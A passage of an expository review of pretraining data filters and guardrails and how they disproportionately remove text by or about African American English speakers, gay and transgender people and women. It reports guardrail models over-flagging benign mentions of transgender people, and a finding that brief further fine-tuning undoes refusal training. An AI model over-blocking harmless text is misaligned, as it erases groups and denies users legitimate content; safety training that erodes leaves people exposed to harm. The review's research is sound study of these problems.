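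Filtering training data may still be useful even though developers now usually train finished models to refuse harmful requests. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that this later training hides what a model has learned without removing it. After they gave a conventionally pretrained model safety training, it refused almost all harmful requests. They then trained it a little further on school mathematics problems, and it complied with 38.8% of the harmful requests.

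A model pretrained only on text with the safest rating still complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, which Maini and colleagues attribute to the model never having seen unsafe material. Including the unsafe text, rewritten to explain its dangers, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Tagging unsafe passages during training, so that the model could avoid such text when generating, lowered it to 8.4%. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), found benefits from starting safety interventions at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

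Rewriting a page avoids deleting it, but replaces the original author's voice. One example in *Safety Pretraining* is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent tells a child that "some people" did "very hurtful things" because of racism. This keeps the subject, but not in the voice of the victims' community or a historian. The part of the conversation printed in the paper leaves out the date, the place and the number of victims.

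*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that filtering can remove an ability. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining data, and their largest model was as weak on medicine as if it had been trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The effect grew with model size. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, which counts against the design of C4's filter, since it removes whole documents.

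If developers can make a model ignorant of medicine by removing medical text, they could presumably make it ignorant of gay life by accident. But the accidental effect should be far smaller, because Rathi and Radford set out to remove a whole subject, whereas C4's blocklist left most harmless pages about gay people in place.

### The case for keeping toxic text

Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filtering reduced models' toxic output but also weakened other abilities. Removing the 14% of C4 that Perspective scored above 0.7 lowered average performance on question answering by 1.2%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. The filtered models were also worse at recognising toxic text. The models best at recognising it were trained on data from which the researchers had removed the *least* toxic pages. This directly harms marginalized groups, since a moderation system that can't recognise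 abuse leaves them exposed to it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its hate speech. Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan produced more toxic output. On prompts about 13 demographic groups, the average toxicity score was 41.4 out of 100 for the model trained on C4 alone and 49.5 for the one with 10% 4chan.

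The order reversed once Li and colleagues steered the models. Steering finds a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. With weak steering, the C4 model scored 36.3 and the 4chan model 16.3, at almost the same loss on general web text. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent toxicity. In a model trained on little toxic text, they argue, toxicity is mixed up with other concepts, so it is hard to suppress on its own. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a common method, produced the same pattern (38.9 against 27.5), but ordinary fine-tuning on good examples made little difference between the models (39.3 against 37.6). The benefit of including 4chan data also shrank when it made up much more than 10% of the total.

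These findings weaken the main reason for filtering, because they suggest that a developer can keep toxic text and still get a model that doesn't produce it. They don't show that marginalized groups are better off. Posts from 4chan are mostly about these groups and seldom written by them. Li and colleagues also used Perspective to score the output, and measured the side effects of steering only on general web text. A steered model could therefore get a low toxicity score partly by not mentioning gay people or Muslims, which is how Xu and colleagues' detoxified GPT-2 had failed.

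## Whether newer filters remove the same groups

Some developers changed their filters because of the audit of C4. Others stopped filtering for offensive content, or stopped explaining how they do it.

### What developers did after 2021

BigScience, a research collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants, rejected C4's approach when it built the multilingual model BLOOM. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) cited the finding that a blocklist had suppressed LGBTQ and AAE text, and argued that automatic filters add their own biases to those of the web. BigScience had people choose the content instead, and participants identified 252 sources at events run with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. It used automatic filters only to separate text "written by humans for humans" from spam and junk, and fluent speakers set the filters' thresholds and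 word lists for each language.

This is close to what Bender and colleagues recommended, but 38% of the corpus still came from Common Crawl, partly because training a model that large required so much text. English also counted as a single language, so AAE speakers had no separate say.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a dataset that uses only web data but filters out adult sites by their addresses. The paper cites the C4 audit as a reason to avoid trained classifiers, except for detecting language. The filter blocks 4.6 million domains and scores other addresses by the words they contain. A news report on same-sex marriage can pass this filter, whereas the paper reports that word rules like C4's easily block medical and legal pages.

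Lists of sites also contain errors. The Falcon team found popular blogging platforms on widely used lists. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a corpus that relies on a list of about 3.7 million entries, the kind schools use to control internet access. Besides pornographic sites, such lists can include social networks where users may post adult material. One wrong entry can remove everything a community has written on a platform.

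Still, RefinedWeb seems to have kept more AAE than C4 did. Deas and colleagues' dialect model labelled 0.12% of RefinedWeb's pages AAE, compared with 0.11% of pages in C4 without the word list and just under 0.08% with it. The two corpora draw on different crawls, and the labels are unreliable, so this is only a rough comparison.

Meta went further and applied no additional filter to the training data for Llama 2, though the data may already have passed through other filters. In *Llama 2* (2023), it gave two main reasons: unfiltered data would make the model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and it would avoid the "accidental demographic erasure sometimes caused by over-scrubbing". Meta conceded that Llama 2 was no less toxic than other models and speculated that the lack of aggressive filtering might be why.

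The Llama 2 paper's figures don't clearly show that lighter filtering makes a model's output more toxic. On a test of toxic output about different groups, the smallest Llama 2 model produced toxic text 21.3% of the time, against 14.5% for a Falcon model of the same size. But the rate was 21.2% for the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 23.4% for the 40-billion-parameter Falcon. The models also differ in many ways besides filtering, so these figures can't isolate its effect.

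In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) looked for decisions about filtering harmful content in 55 technical reports on English language models, most of them chosen from public leaderboards. They concluded that disclosure has declined. An early generation of models had no filter for harmful content. Some developers later described their filters in detail and released the results, but more recent reports tend to give only a sentence or two of general description. They found no mention of such filtering in some reports, including those on Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

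This conclusion comes from reading the reports, not from yearly counts, and the newest models in the survey date from 2024. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open corpus, also finds little disclosure by developers, and says that "we know next to nothing about the pretraining data used for Claude". A company that doesn't disclose a filter may still use one. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. But outsiders can audit only published filters, which may differ from the ones behind the most widely used systems.

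T5 is the only model that the survey links by name to the old word list. Deas and colleagues note that some later corpora include C4, and the list seems to survive mainly in this way. The C4 portion of those corpora lacks the pages that the list removed, though other crawls may bring some of them back.

### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven published filters on five samples of about 103,000 pages each from an August 2024 crawl. They found mentions of named people in the text and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions. They classed the people as Western or post-colonial, with some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, counted as post-colonial.

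| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
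| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Among people of the same origin, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed text about women at least as often as text about men, and C4's list removed it nearly twice as often. Part of this gap reflects the list's intended purpose, because among Western women, these filters removed text about pornographic actors most often. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily harmful, but point out that it leaves less text about women in the corpus.

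The list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people. This is consistent with its high removal rate for AAE, because the study counted mentions of people with a Wikidata entry, regardless of who wrote them. A newspaper profile of a Black senator counts as a mention of a post-colonial person, even if it contains no AAE.

The rates for different kinds of filter are not directly comparable because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists and toxicity classifiers to single sentences but the quality filters to whole documents. C4's filter drops the entire page, so its real removal rates would be higher than those in the table. The low rates for the toxicity classifiers also depend on the threshold. A sentence counted as toxic only if Perspective API gave it a score of at least 0.8. Welbl and colleagues used the same classifier with far lower thresholds and removed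 much more text.

Quality filters removed far more text and more of the mentions of men, but they are a poor substitute for a toxicity filter. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The one modelled on pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both filters kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall, perhaps because a well-written page can quote or contain abuse.

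### Quality filters and dialect

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages from RedPajama-v2. They used 235,490 pages that the dialect model labelled AAE with a probability of at least 0.8, and an equal number that it labelled White-aligned at the same threshold. Thirteen filters gave the White-aligned pages better scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as a model of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains hardly any AAE.

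This is weaker evidence than the count suggests. At that level of confidence, most of the model's AAE labels in C4 were wrong, and a quality filter should reject a list of search terms mislabelled as AAE. The test also compared average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages each filter would remove at the threshold a developer would choose.

Deas and colleagues then ran the filters on more reliable examples of AAE: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. That is mildly reassuring, because the conversations are the closest to everyday speech, but the test included no White-aligned conversations for comparison.

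A filter for educational content may remove much more AAE than C4's word list did. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb, a large open corpus, that a classifier rates as educational. According to Deas and colleagues, about 0.03% of FineWeb's pages are labelled AAE, compared with only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. That share is about 97% lower, whereas the word list lowered the share in C4 by about 32%. Some of the difference is probably due to the lists of search terms mislabelled as AAE, since the classifier wouldn't rate any of them as educational.

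Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier responds to style as well as substance. Reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia articles would have changed its decision on about 7% of them from reject to accept. They did not test dialect, but a classifier that can mistake formatting for educational value might also penalise a useful page for being informal.

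Researchers have also reported problems with filters that don't use a list of offensive words. *AboutMe* (2024), by Lucy and colleagues, studied English data filters using the self-descriptions on people's websites. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite it as evidence that language filters can exclude speakers of non-standard varieties of English. Another popular measure of a page's quality is whether Reddit users have linked to it. Le Scao and colleagues cite research that found that models trained on pages chosen this way favored American views.

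### Transgender people and guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues extended the audit to guardrails, the models that check prompts and answers for unsafe content while a system is in use. They compared four filters with three guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came out of academic research. A filter can remove mentions of a group before training, and a guardrail can then block mentions of the same group when the system is in use. The researchers call this "epistemic erasure", the disproportionate removal of marginalized people from what a model can learn and say.

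| Share of sentences flagged | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT, a classifier of abusive language | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The paper's table doesn't support its conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups. C4's list was the only one of the four filters that flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. The double removal therefore threatens transgender people mainly where a developer combines that list, or one like it, with a guardrail. The list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than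 mentions of men.

The guardrails partly agreed with the word list, which dates from 2012. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the list scored about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard agreed with those two guardrails less than the list did, scoring 0.34 and 0.30. The overlap between the list and the guardrails could mean that the guardrails react to sexual vocabulary regardless of context or that many of the sentences were in fact explicit, and kappa can't distinguish the two.

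The larger problem is that the group rates come only from sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they do not measure the share of all transgender mentions that a filter would remove. Suppose the list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. If other filters flag another 20 about the first group but only 5 about the second, the list accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first and 80% about the second, even though it removes 2% of all sentences about each group.

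The published rates also don't quite fit this description. If every sentence triggered at least one of the four filters, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. Either the set of sentences or the rates must differ from what the paper describes, so the word list's gap of 28 percentage points needs to be measured again on text that wasn't selected this way.

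### What human readers would keep

Stranisci and colleagues asted two linguistics students to weigh the harm of keeping each of 500 sentences against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept praised two film characters, a "baby dyke" and a drag queen. Another, flagged by Dolma's classifier, described how doctors examine warts.

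These percentages are not error rates for the filters, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be milder than sentences that every system flags. The paper also acknowledges that two students can't represent the range of opinion about harm. The two agreed on 85% of the sentences, for a kappa of 0.46.

They sometimes gave generous reasons for keeping text. They wanted to keep an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but marked similar advertisements for removal as demeaning to sex workers. By contrast, Dodge and colleagues, who read whole pages, had classed only a minority of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" as harmless. A harmless sentence can appear on a harmful page, and asking people whether they would remove text is different from asking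 whether it is offensive.

### Alternatives to deleting pages

The simplest remedy is for developers to publish how often a filter removes text about or by different groups. Stranisci and colleagues recommend this for word lists, and *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide for researchers who work with language models, advises them to justify their filters and test them for bias. Few do, though Stranisci and Hardmeier single out Dolma's developers for testing their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. Some evidence suggests that publication changes practice, since the teams behind BLOOM and RefinedWeb both cited the C4 audit when explaining their designs.

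Consulting the affected communities could improve both the filters and the choice of sources. BLOOM, a large project, did this for languages, but its developers did not measure whether it served marginalized groups better. Consultation may also correct assumptions about what people want. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White-aligned English, which suggests that a model should understand AAE without necessarily writing it. They also warn that collecting more AAE without its speakers' consent could expose private information.

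Less biased classifiers would help, but a classifier can treat one group fairly and another badly. Dolma's classifier flagged mentions of transgender people no more often than mentions of cisgender people, yet it removed mentions of Western women three times as often as those of Western men. In the later audit, it flagged 50.9% of mentions of people questioning their gender, compared with 23.5% of mentions of men. Perspective API treated the four groups of named people almost equally at a high threshold, although Welbl and colleagues had found it much more likely to score AAE tweets as toxic. Developers would need to test a classifier on each group separately, at the threshold they plan to use.

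Developers could also filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that sufficiently large models, trained for long enough, can benefit from training on all of Common Crawl. If so, the usual argument for quality filters, that they make models more capable, should weaken as models grow. The result wouldn't address the separate concern that a model will learn to imitate abuse.

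Removing words or passages instead of whole pages most directly addresses the flaw in C4's filter. A 5,000-word court report containing one listed word would lose only that word. But a word list is too crude for this as well, because a 5,000-word pornographic story with 200 listed words would keep the other 4,800. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier that uses the text on both sides of each token, so it can distinguish a medical "virus" from a computer virus and mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter".

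Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens did less damage to a model's other abilities than filtering whole documents. In one method they replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder, and in the other they left the tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them.

The second method could suit reclaimed slurs, because a model might learn from a conversation that contains one without learning to produce it. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the results for medicine may not apply. Rathi and Radford note that medical terms appear mostly in medical text, whereas the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text. Even a small increase in wrong labels made their filter much less effective. Toxicity labels are less reliable than medical ones, and their errors disproportionately affect AAE and mentions of gay people. Filtering by passage would remove less text per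 error, but the errors would still affect the same groups.
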